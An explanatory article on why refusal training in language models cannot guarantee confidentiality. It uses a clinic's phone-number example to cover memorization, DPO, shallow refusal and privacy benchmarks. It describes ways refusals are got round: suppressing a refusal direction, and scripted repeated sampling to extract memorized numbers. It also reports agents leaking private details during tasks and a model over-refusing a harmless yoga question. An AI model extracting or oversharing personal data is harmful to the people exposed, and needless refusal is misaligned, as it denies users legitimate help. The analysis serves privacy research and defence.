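# Why refusal training does not guarantee data protection

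## Where an AI system holds data, and what counts as a guarantee

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline certain requests. Companies that build chatbots do it after the main training phase, partly to stop models from revealing private or confidential information. If someone asks such a chatbot for a stranger's phone number, it will usually politely decline. But whether the number is safe depends on where copies of it are, who can access them, and what, if anything, limits those people.

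### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It handles text in pieces called tokens, each of which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English, so a phone number takes up a few tokens. To answer a question, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers.

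The probabilities depend on the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a neural network. Training sets these numbers, and nobody writes facts into them by hand. The model predicts the next token in real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better.

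Developers train language models in stages. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet. This produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token. Given a quiz question, a base model may answer it or continue with more quiz questions, since both patterns are common on the web. Given the first half of a clinic's contact list, it will produce something that looks like the second half.

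Fine-tuning comes next, which is further training on a smaller dataset, such as well-written answers to questions. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalize those they don't want. Refusal training uses the same methods. Developers fine-tune the model on requests it should decline, paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for refusing. Refusal training is one part of behavioral alignment, which means training a model to follow a policy and judging the result by its outputs.

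The weights normally stay fixed while a model answers, but the context, which is the text the model is working from, changes from one conversation to the next. It includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. *Context windows*, documentation from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Anthropic's largest context windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to its *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The user often sees only part of the context, because many products insert instructions and notes before the user's first message.

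A model is also only one component of the product that people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and puts them into the context before the model answers.

### One phone number in five places

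Suppose a clinic has a patient's mobile number on file and runs an AI assistant that handles appointments. The number could be in any of five places.

The number may be in the training files. The clinic may have left an appointment list on an open web page that a crawler copied, or given old patient emails to a contractor for fine-tuning. Sensitive material does reach training files. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a survey of how language-model systems expose personal data, cites a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers train on. The developer's engineers, the workers who clean and label the data, and anyone who breaks into the storage can read the number in these files. If the number came from a public archive, anyone can download it.

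Training on those files may then encode the number in the weights in a recoverable form, which researchers call memorization. Weights have no field marked "phone number" that an engineer could look up or erase, so engineers usually find out what the weights contain by running the model and looking at its output. Anyone who can send the model messages might therefore be able to extract the number. Some developers also publish their weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it on their own computer and train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such models and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

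The number is certainly in the clinic's document store, the database where the assistant looks up appointments. It is stored there as ordinary text, which clinic staff with a login can read, as can the administrators and perhaps the company that hosts the database. The assistant also gives access to anyone who can get it to fetch the record, unless access control blocks the fetch. Access control is a set of rules, enforced by software outside the model, about which data a user's request may reach.

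Once the system fetches the record, the number is in the context as plain text, whether or not it was ever in the training data. The assistant may then reveal it in an answer to the person in the chat, or in an email if it can send them. The number may also outlast the conversation. In products with a memory feature, as Anthropic explains, the model writes notes in one conversation and the software adds them to the context of the next.

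Finally, the provider of the chatbot may keep a transcript. As of September 2025, according to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic kept ordinary consumer conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise, while Google's default for Gemini was 18 months. Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down could extend this to three years at Google and ten at Anthropic. Google's human reviewers read some Gemini conversations. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI, in a lawsuit by *The New York Times*, to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, containing more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. For leaks of this kind, Mireshghallah and Li's table of incidents lists the model's role as "Model not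 directly involved".

These copies are largely independent of one another. If the clinic deletes the patient's record from its database, the transcript remains, and so does whatever training left in the weights. Providers also train later models on some of the conversations they keep, which can put the number back into a set of training files.

### What a guarantee consists of

The patient wants confidentiality. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects official definitions of the term, and its *confidentiality* entry includes the one from the US security rule for health records: the information "is not made available or disclosed to unauthorized persons or processes". "Made available" covers a database left open, even if nobody has read it yet. "Processes" covers software, so the clinic can fail the patient by passing the number to a program that has no right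 to it, even if no person ever sees it.

A guarantee of confidentiality is a precise claim about how far a system keeps data confidential. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives a general form for such claims, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". For data in an AI system, it helps to split this into four parts: what data is protected, against whom, what access they have, and what limit is placed on disclosure.

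Defining what is protected is difficult. Katz and Lindell use the example of an encrypted employment contract. One might require that no attacker can work out any digit of the salary, but an encryption scheme could meet that requirement and still leak whether the salary is above $100,000. Similarly, an assistant that never prints the whole phone number might still give out the last four digits, confirm a correct guess, or reveal that the person is a patient of the clinic.

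The next two parts describe the attacker. In a presentation for NIST, Vassilev lists capabilities an attacker might have: control over the training set, the model or the source code, or just the ability to send queries. A stranger typing into the clinic's chat window can only send queries. A contractor with a copy of the weights can do much more, so a guarantee that holds against the stranger may not hold against the contractor.

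The limit need not be zero. MIT's course notes *What is Security?* (2023) give the example of a cash machine whose designers want an attacker to have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of successfully posing as a customer. A guarantee for the phone number might apply to anyone who can send the clinic's assistant whatever messages they like but has no login to its database. Using the assistant would raise that person's chance of naming the patient's number by at most one in a million.

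The words "whatever messages they like" matter because nobody can foresee every strategy an attacker might use. For that reason, Katz and Lindell allow a definition to limit what attackers are able to do, but never which strategy they use. A claim of this kind needs a mechanism behind it, such as access control that prevents the assistant from reading the record. For training data, the mechanism could be differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the resulting model.

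Guarantees do fail when their assumptions are false. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that had been proven secure, but when engineers put them on smart cards, attackers could work out the key by measuring how much power the card used. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that attackers could not take such measurements. Similarly, no guarantee about the clinic's assistant will stop somebody from tricking the receptionist. But because the assumptions are written down, people can check them in advance and find out after a failure which one was false.

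### What 999 refusals out of 1,000 show

A refusal rate, unlike a guarantee, is an average over requests that testers chose. The testers collect requests that the model should decline, send them to the model, and count the refusals.

Suppose the clinic's supplier sends the assistant 1,000 requests for patients' phone numbers, once each, and it refuses 999. This gives a useful but loose estimate. If ordinary users ask much as the testers did, roughly one such request in a thousand will succeed, but a single failure in 1,000 random trials is compatible (at the usual 95% confidence level) with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day.

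A person who wants one particular number and can choose what to send has no reason to pick a request at random from the supplier's list. One of the 1,000 requests worked, and anyone who finds that request, or a better one that the testers never thought of, can use it. The MIT notes make the same point with a car stereo. Switching it on and off 10,000 times is a good test of whether it works for drivers, but random testing will never find the malicious USB device that hijacks the car.

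The person can also repeat a request. Jones and colleagues measured how often a fixed request gets a given kind of output when sent repeatedly, and found that many requests that nearly always fail occasionally succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a thousand, that chance reaches 50% after about 700 attempts and 95% after about 3,000. With p at one in a hundred, 300 attempts are enough for 95%. A provider can make this harder by limiting how many messages an account may send, but that control is outside the model.

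Two very different assistants can both score 999 out of 1,000 on a test that samples one answer per request. With the first, every request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, so an attacker will probably need many attempts. With the second, 999 of the requests never succeed and one always does, so an attacker who finds that request needs to send only one message.

An average can also hide the one person whose data is exposed. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that "privacy is not an average-case metric". They illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defense for training data that reveals only whether one particular person's record was in the data. It gives that person no privacy but fully protects everyone else, so it scores very well on tests that average over all records, and its score improves as testers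 include more records. If each of the clinic's 1,000 test requests concerned a different patient, the 999 refusals would not protect the patient in the one request that was not refused.

Forecasting from test results can estimate risk much better than a refusal rate alone, but it can't set a limit that holds for every attacker. Jones and colleagues used the most successful requests in a small test to forecast the worst case in a much larger number. When they used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Those experiments concerned dangerous chemical and biological information, not personal data. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which is no longer true if an attacker changes tactics.

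More testing of this kind would not close a more basic gap. All 1,000 requests went to the assistant, and none went to the storage that holds the training files, to the clinic's database through a staff login, or to the provider's archive of transcripts. Before anyone can say how much a refusal protects the patient, they need to know which of the five places refusal training affects: the training files, the weights, the document store, the context or the saved conversations.

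## What refusal training changes in a model, and what it protects

Refusal training changes the weights but not the other four places that hold data. The training files, the clinic's document store and the archive of saved conversations stay the same, so a phone number in any of them is as readable as before. The software still fetches the same records into the context. Refusal training changes how likely the model is to repeat those records or something it memorized in earlier training.

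### How developers train a model to refuse

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three stages. In the first, people write example answers. For a request such as "What is this patient's mobile number?", the example might be a two-sentence refusal that suggests calling the clinic. The model trains on these examples by next-token prediction, just as it did on web pages, and after enough of them it tends to decline similar requests.

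The second stage uses comparisons because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. The developer has the model produce two answers to the same request. One might contain a phone number while the other declines. A person, or sometimes another AI model, picks the better answer. A separate program called a reward model learns from many such choices to score answers. Only the difference between two answers' scores matters. Under the standard formula, an answer has a one in two chance of being picked over another with the same score, and about a one in 3,000 chance of being picked over one that scores 8 points higher.

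The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developer also subtracts a penalty from the score based on how far the model has moved from its state before this stage. Without the penalty, the model could start producing kinds of text that the reward model scores wrongly, or repeating a few stock answers.

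Direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, leaves out the separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it directly raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one. DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently ranks it, so a pair has almost no further effect once the model strongly favors the refusal.

No one looks for phone numbers in the weights at any stage of refusal training. The person comparing two answers doesn't need to know whether the phone number in the worse one is real.

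### Why the probability falls but doesn't reach zero

For reward training with a drift penalty, there is an exact formula for the best possible result. Rafailov and colleagues give it as:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

In this formula, x is the request and y is one possible answer. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, r(x,y) is the answer's reward, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. π*(y|x) is the answer's probability after ideal training. ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

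Training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. A low reward makes this factor small, but any finite reward keeps it above zero, so the trained model can still give any answer that the starting model could.

Suppose the starting model has memorized a patient's number and gives it with probability 0.2 when someone asks. Suppose also that β is 1, and that the answer with the number scores 8 lower than all the other answers, which share the same reward. Since exp(−8) is about 0.000335, the memorized answer's share shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.000067, while the other answers keep their 0.8. Rescaling gives a probability of about 0.000084, or one in 12,000, compared with one in five before training. A stronger drift penalty weakens the effect, so with β at 2 the same reward gap leaves a probability of about 0.0046, or one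 in 220.

The formula also means that two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other. The people comparing answers rarely know the patient's real number, so they will usually mark down a correct number and an invented one equally. If the starting model was ten times as likely to give the correct number as a particular wrong one, the trained model is too. It gives out numbers much less often, but the ones it gives are as likely to be right as before.

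The formula is an idealization that describes what perfect training would achieve on each request separately. Actual training runs for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of requests, and each step changes weights that all requests share. Training improves an average over that sample, and a request unlike any in the sample contributes nothing to that average. Even the drop from 20% to 0.008% is not assured for such a request, because how far the probability falls, if at all, depends on how the training carries over. A guarantee would require the 0.008% figure to hold for every message an attacker might send.

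### Where refusal sits in a model

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that refusal training mainly changes the beginning of a model's answer. They compared the base versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with the versions trained to refuse. On 330 harmful requests, the base models gave harmful answers 69% and 85% of the time, and the trained versions 0% and 2%.

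They then made the base models start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let them finish it. The base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers only 2% and 1% of the time, nearly as rarely as the trained models. The team also compared the probabilities that the base and trained models gave each token in harmful answers. These differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained models continued it more than half the time.

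Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples, because people don't naturally write answers that give half the harmful material and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces other openings, so it rarely gets penalized for what would follow them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. After "I cannot fulfill", even a base model predicts the rest of a refusal with fairly high confidence, so the later tokens leave few prediction errors for training to correct.

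This could be a problem for personal data, because a private detail often comes late in an answer. If the clinic's assistant drafts a referral letter with the patient's number in the fourth paragraph, the letter's opening gives it no reason to refuse. Qi and colleagues tested harmful instructions in general, so their percentages don't apply to cases like this one, though the mechanism might.

Developers can train refusal to go deeper. Qi and colleagues did so by adding examples in which an answer starts with harmful text and then turns into a refusal, which made several common attacks less effective. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented the training examples in stages, which suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as ordinary DPO, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and the 100th token. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence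 for shallow refusal comes from selected models and settings and does not establish that refusal training affects only style.

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. A direction is a pattern in those numbers that can be stronger or weaker. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and found in each model one direction that governed refusal. When they suppressed it, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused, with little loss of their other abilities. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

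*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 groups of refusals, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found clearly different directions for many of them. Strengthening any one of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly affected how it refused. But when the direction for safety refusals was suppressed, the model still declined 30% to 50% of requests in some of the other groups, such as incomplete questions. None of the 11 groups was specifically about personal data. A model may also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse. *Minionese*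 (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which a model's activations could still indicate that a request was harmful after an attack had stopped the refusal.

The number of directions matters less for the patient than what happened when researchers suppressed them. Suppressing a direction adds no information to a model, so if the model then gives an answer it had been refusing to give, it already had the information it needed for that answer.

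### What refusals prevent in ordinary use

Most people who might get a patient's number out of a chatbot are not attackers. Some are curious, and some don't realize they are asking for anything private. If 10,000 people each asked the model in the worked example for the number once, about 2,000 would get it before training and, on average, fewer than one would afterwards. In Qi and colleagues' results on harmful requests, the rates fell from 69% and 85% to almost nothing, which shows that real training can have effects on this scale when people ask plainly. Aligned chatbots also repeat memorized training text less often than base models do in ordinary use.

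Refusals also make casual misuse harder. A man who directly asks a model for his former partner's new address will probably get a refusal. To go further, he has to learn how to get around the refusal, find a model without refusal training, or keep trying. Many people in his position presumably give up, although none of the studies above measured that.

A refusal also requires less preparation than most other protections. Access control requires somebody to sort the records and write rules about them beforehand. A model can refuse because of what a conversation reveals, even if nobody labeled the information as private. How useful this is depends on how well the model judges who should receive which information.

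### Judging whether sharing suits the setting

The usual standard for that judgment is contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of its setting. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists the five things that describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared.

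A clinic can appropriately give a patient's phone number to a laboratory so that the laboratory can call with test results, but it shouldn't sell the same number to a gym. A model that refused to pass on any phone number would block both disclosures. Access control can stop the gym from getting the number, but it can't easily determine whether a particular message to the laboratory needs to mention the patient's depression, which a model with good judgment could do.

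Mireshghallah and colleagues built ConfAIde, one of the first tests of this judgment. In its hardest part, three people in a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the colleague mustn't find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting. The model is told to respect privacy and has to write either a summary for everyone who attended or a to-do list for the colleague. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%.

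The easier parts of the test suggest that GPT-4 had more trouble judging who should receive information than recognizing that it was sensitive. Its sensitivity ratings for types of information had a correlation of 0.8 with people's ratings, but the correlation fell to 0.1 for short stories about who should learn what. The model could recognize medical information as sensitive and still pass it to the wrong person. The test used only 20 meeting transcripts, and the models tested are now several generations old.

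Later tests gave models more information to keep track of. CIMemories (2025) gives a model a long profile of a user and asks it to carry out tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Each task calls for only some of the facts in the profile. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models shared inappropriate facts at rates of up to 69%.

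Training can improve a model's judgment about what to share, but it can also damage it. *It Takes Two* (2026) started with a small model that leaked about 26% of the facts it should have withheld, counting any fact leaked at least once over 48 of these tasks. With a training method aimed at contextual integrity, the figure stayed below 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes, such as being more helpful, could damage its ability to tell necessary sharing from inappropriate sharing. One such model brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes a well-behaved model on its own data therefore can't assume that the model will still make this distinction well.

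Researchers also test agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), AgentDAM, a 2025 test of agents that browse the web, put sensitive data into the task description and counted any use of it as a leak, whoever received it. *CI-Work* (2026) came closer to contextual integrity by simulating office work in which an agent had to pass on some facts and hold back others. Agents leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to people inside the company. The recipient evidently affected what they disclosed, but a boss has no general right to information such as a colleague's medical history.

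The largest of these tests, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), ran 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of 11 services, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent found the candidate's background check among the files and included details from it that the manager had no need to see. The share of tasks with at least one such leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks.

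These rates don't represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that invite oversharing, such as asking for a briefing that a reader could understand on its own, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. For the same reason, comparing the 32.5% with GPT-4's 39% from 2023 doesn't show that models have barely improved. Comparisons within the test are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in different agent software, OpenClaw, so the model's training accounts for only part of the result. Running each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

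The agents were more careful with information that almost anyone would recognize as sensitive. On average, they gave away 17% of the credit card details they should have withheld and 29% of the US Social Security numbers, but 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. The instructions in these tasks never asked for the protected details, so the agents had no improper request to refuse. They leaked the details by including too much information while doing legitimate tasks.

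### Preference training against leaked names

Developers can also aim this kind of training directly at memorized personal data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned small models on documents full of personal details, including about 26,000 discharge summaries from a German hospital and a set of invented financial documents. The models didn't need these details for their tasks; with the financial documents, for instance, they only had to name the document type. The researchers then gave each model passages that broke off just before a name or address and counted how often it filled in the right one.

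To reduce leakage, the models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of passages. The worse passage in each pair contained personal details, and the better one was the same text with those details masked. The models therefore learned to prefer masking personal details to revealing them, which is close to refusal training but doesn't teach the models to explain the refusal.

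On the financial documents, this worked for some kinds of data:

| Type of data | Correct items before DPO | Correct items after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,601 | 2,616 | −27% |
| Addresses | 990 | 295 | −70% |
| Email addresses | 2,695 | 2,586 | −4% |

The model's accuracy on its task also fell from 87% to 79%. Szep and colleagues don't explain why email addresses barely changed.

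On the hospital records, the benefit depended on the size of the model. The researchers drew 32 random continuations of each passage and counted the correct names. DPO cut the count from 226 to 14 for a model with 8 billion weights, but only from 71 to 42 for one with 1 billion. The researchers also trained the smaller model five times and used a looser count that accepted any name from anywhere in the records. By that count, the average went from 1,562 to 1,343, but the results of single runs varied by about a thousand, so the difference could easily be chance.

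The gain from DPO nearly vanished when the researchers worded their requests differently. With the original wording, the small model produced about 1,000 distinct names with DPO and 1,300 without it, by the looser count. With the alternative wording that drew out the most names, it produced about 17,100 with DPO and 17,700 without it. The idealized formula does not rule this out, because the DPO pairs were passages from the documents and the new requests looked different from those passages.

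However, the original base model, which had never seen the hospital's records, scored about 17,300 on the same test. It was presumably producing common German names, many of which were bound to appear somewhere in the records. On the strict count, which required the right name in the right place, no version of the model produced more than two names with any of the wordings. The experiment therefore shows that the protection depended on the wording of the request, but not that thousands of patients' names leaked out of the weights. Because the study measured only outputs, it also doesn't show whether DPO removed any names from the weights or just made them less likely to appear after passages like those used in DPO training.

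### When there is no record to delete

In all of these cases, a copy of the private fact exists, and somebody could in principle delete it or restrict access to it. Language models can also infer facts that nobody wrote down. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) cites several studies on this, including one from 2024 in which Staab and colleagues had models infer personal attributes from ordinary text.

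Suppose a woman mentions on a hobby forum, over a few weeks, that she can't stand the smell of coffee any more, has switched to alcohol-free beer, and needs a bigger apartment by spring. Someone pastes her posts into a chatbot and asks what is going on in her life. The model may well answer that she is probably pregnant, even though no file contains that information and she may not have told anyone.

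Refusal matters most in cases like this, because the protections that work on stored data mostly don't apply. There is no record of a pregnancy to delete from a database, and access control can't help when the posts are public and the person asking supplies them. Differential privacy limits how much a model reveals about the people in its training data, but this woman doesn't have to be in that data. Unlearning, which means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, would have to remove the general knowledge that pregnancy can put people off coffee, which a clinic's assistant needs. The provider can still train the model to decline the question, or add an output filter that catches the answer.

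Refusal is still only a partial protection, because the person asking can take the same posts to another model or read them carefully themselves. Developers also can't train a model to refuse all such inferences, because some are legitimate, as when a doctor describes a patient's symptoms and asks what they suggest. The model again has to judge who is asking and why, usually with only the asker's word to go on. The clues may also be spread over several conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduced a test for this problem, called MemJoin.

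Sometimes an inference does become a record. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* describes agents with a memory feature that carry their own guesses about a user into later conversations, often treating them as settled. A stored guess can do harm, especially if it is wrong, but *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) points out that people can look through an application's memory and remove personal data from it. If the model instead infers the pregnancy again each time somebody pastes in the posts, there is no entry to remove, and the asker gets an answer unless the model declines.

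## How training data are memorized

When a chatbot infers a pregnancy from forum posts, no file contains the fact. Suppose instead that the clinic patient's phone number was in the training files. Whether anyone can get it back out of the weights depends on how often it appeared, how large the model is, and how much the surrounding text gives away. (Whether memorization makes the weights a copy in law is a matter for the courts.)

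### Why training rewards exact copies

When the training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, it applies a penalty, called the loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to that token. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, write the loss for fine-tuning as:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is everything before it in the answer, and x is the input, which the model is given but doesn't have to predict. The loss is zero only if the model gives every actual token a probability of 1.

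General knowledge of language greatly reduces the loss on most text. After "the clinic opens at nine in the", a model can predict "morning" without having seen that page. But general knowledge doesn't help it predict the digits of a phone number. If each digit is one token and the model can only guess, it gives each a probability of one in ten, so a ten-digit number adds 10 × ln 10, or about 23, to the loss. The model can eliminate that penalty only by encoding the number in its weights. The loss is calculated the same way for facts that developers want the model to know, such as the boiling point of ethanol, so the formula doesn't distinguish them from a phone number.

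Schwarzschild and colleagues studied memorization by fine-tuning models to rewrite emails. They planted records in which the rewritten email ended with the sender's name and a random four-digit code. In some runs the original email also contained the code, and in others the researchers blanked it out. When the original contained the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it once it was removed, even after extensive repetition in training. When the code was missing from the original, the models could reduce the loss only by memorizing it, and they could come to recall it reliably.

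### What makes memorization more likely

Each appearance of a text changes the weights only slightly, and later training can undo the change, so memorization depends heavily on repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, after inserting biographies, book passages and other material. They randomly chose how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole training set, so a password that occurs once is at more risk in a small set than in a large one. The models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

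Both findings suggest that a phone number is at greater risk in a clinic's own fine-tuning data than on one page of a web crawl, because fine-tuning sets are small and come last in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise found that codes appearing a few times very late in training could leave a stronger trace than codes repeated far more often earlier. Szep and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models memorized text that appeared only once in their training data.

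Larger models memorize more. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from the Pile, a public training set. They gave models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text before each address or number. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%.

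A longer matching prompt also makes memorized text easier to extract, probably because it narrows down which passage the model is continuing. The words "call us on" come before millions of phone numbers, but a sentence that names the clinic, the day and the nurse may come before only one. Distinctive wording around a private detail can therefore make that detail easier to recover.

The type of detail also made a large difference. The largest model completed about 20% of the email addresses but only about 4% of the phone numbers (six out of 142). Subramani and colleagues suggest that phone numbers may be hard for models to memorize. Another possibility is that the model guessed some of the email addresses, since many contain the owner's name.

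### Four definitions of memorization

Researchers use several tests for memorization, and a model can pass one and fail another. The most common test, verbatim continuation, gives the model 50 tokens from a training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Testers usually use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, so the model gives the same answer each time. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, Carlini and colleagues used a test of this general kind to show that GPT-J, an open model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. The test suits developers, who have the training files, better than outsiders, who would need to know the text leading up to the secret they wanted to extract.

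Extraction without prior knowledge of the data is closer to what a stranger could do. The tester sends the model random scraps of text, or a request such as "Please list some phone numbers", then compares the output with the training files. Like a refusal rate, the result covers only the prompts the tester tried.

In a test of association, the tester gives the model a person's name and asks for a detail about them, as in "The phone number of Maria Lopez is". Someone looking for a particular person's details would ask in this way. A model might fail this test even if it can continue the web page that lists her number, because the page never puts the name and number together in that form.

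Probabilistic extraction measures how many tries it would take to get the text out, rather than whether a single try succeeds. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* because chatbots normally pick tokens with some randomness and users can ask again.

### Refusals and repeated tries

By the earlier formula for repeated requests, if a single try produces the memorized text with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. In the worked example, refusal training cut q for a memorized phone number from 20% to about 0.008%, or one in 12,000. Over 10,000 tries, the number still has about a 57% chance of appearing at least once. For a 95% chance of getting the number, an attacker would need 14 tries before refusal training and about 36,000 after it.

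Getting through 36,000 refusals is a real obstacle for a person typing, but much less of one for a script, because a simple search can pick out the few answers that contain a number. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check sensitive details such as phone numbers and credit card numbers by other means, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which answer is right.

The calculation assumes that no message limit stops the attacker and that every answer has some chance of appearing. Some software discards all but the most likely tokens at each step, which could make a very unlikely answer impossible to get with that wording of the request. But the attacker can look for a wording with a higher q.

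Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries on base models, which have had no refusal training. They used 10,000 passages from the Pile's collection of emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. A model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3% of the passages with greedy decoding and 9.04% with random sampling and enough tries. For a model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

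For one passage, greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens correctly but got the next one wrong, because the correct token was only the second most likely. Random sampling sometimes picked that token, and it reproduced the whole passage about one time in six.

With enough tries, a model might produce a passage by luck, so the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. Even with 500,000 tries, only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing in the output, compared with 4.4% of the training passages. The results also support limiting the number of messages, because an attacker with fewer than ten tries could reliably recover almost none of the passages.

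### How one person's data can expose another's

Memorization of one record also depends on which other records are in the training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia text. They had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into the text, each exactly once. They then prompted the model with 25,000 random ten-token snippets of web text and counted the email addresses it produced.

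The model did not output some addresses just after training on them, but did after training on other text. In some settings, these addresses made up as much as a third of all the memorization the researchers found. The trigger was usually later text containing the same names. When the researchers deleted that text and repeated the training, the model no longer output 167 of 177 such addresses.

They also trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. Under random sampling, the model trained on half of them revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Some of the increase came from addresses that were already in the smaller training sets. Addresses in the first tenth were revealed up to about 7.5 times as often once the other nine tenths were added.

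The researchers also removed from the training data every email address the model had revealed, retrained it, and sent the same 25,000 prompts. The model then revealed different addresses, and it took four rounds of deleting and retraining before it revealed none. Retraining on unchanged data exposed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result. Borkar and colleagues think the new addresses were already close to coming out, since the original model had given them relatively high probabilities. If one patient asks the clinic to delete her emails and the clinic retrains its model without them, the model could start revealing another patient's address.

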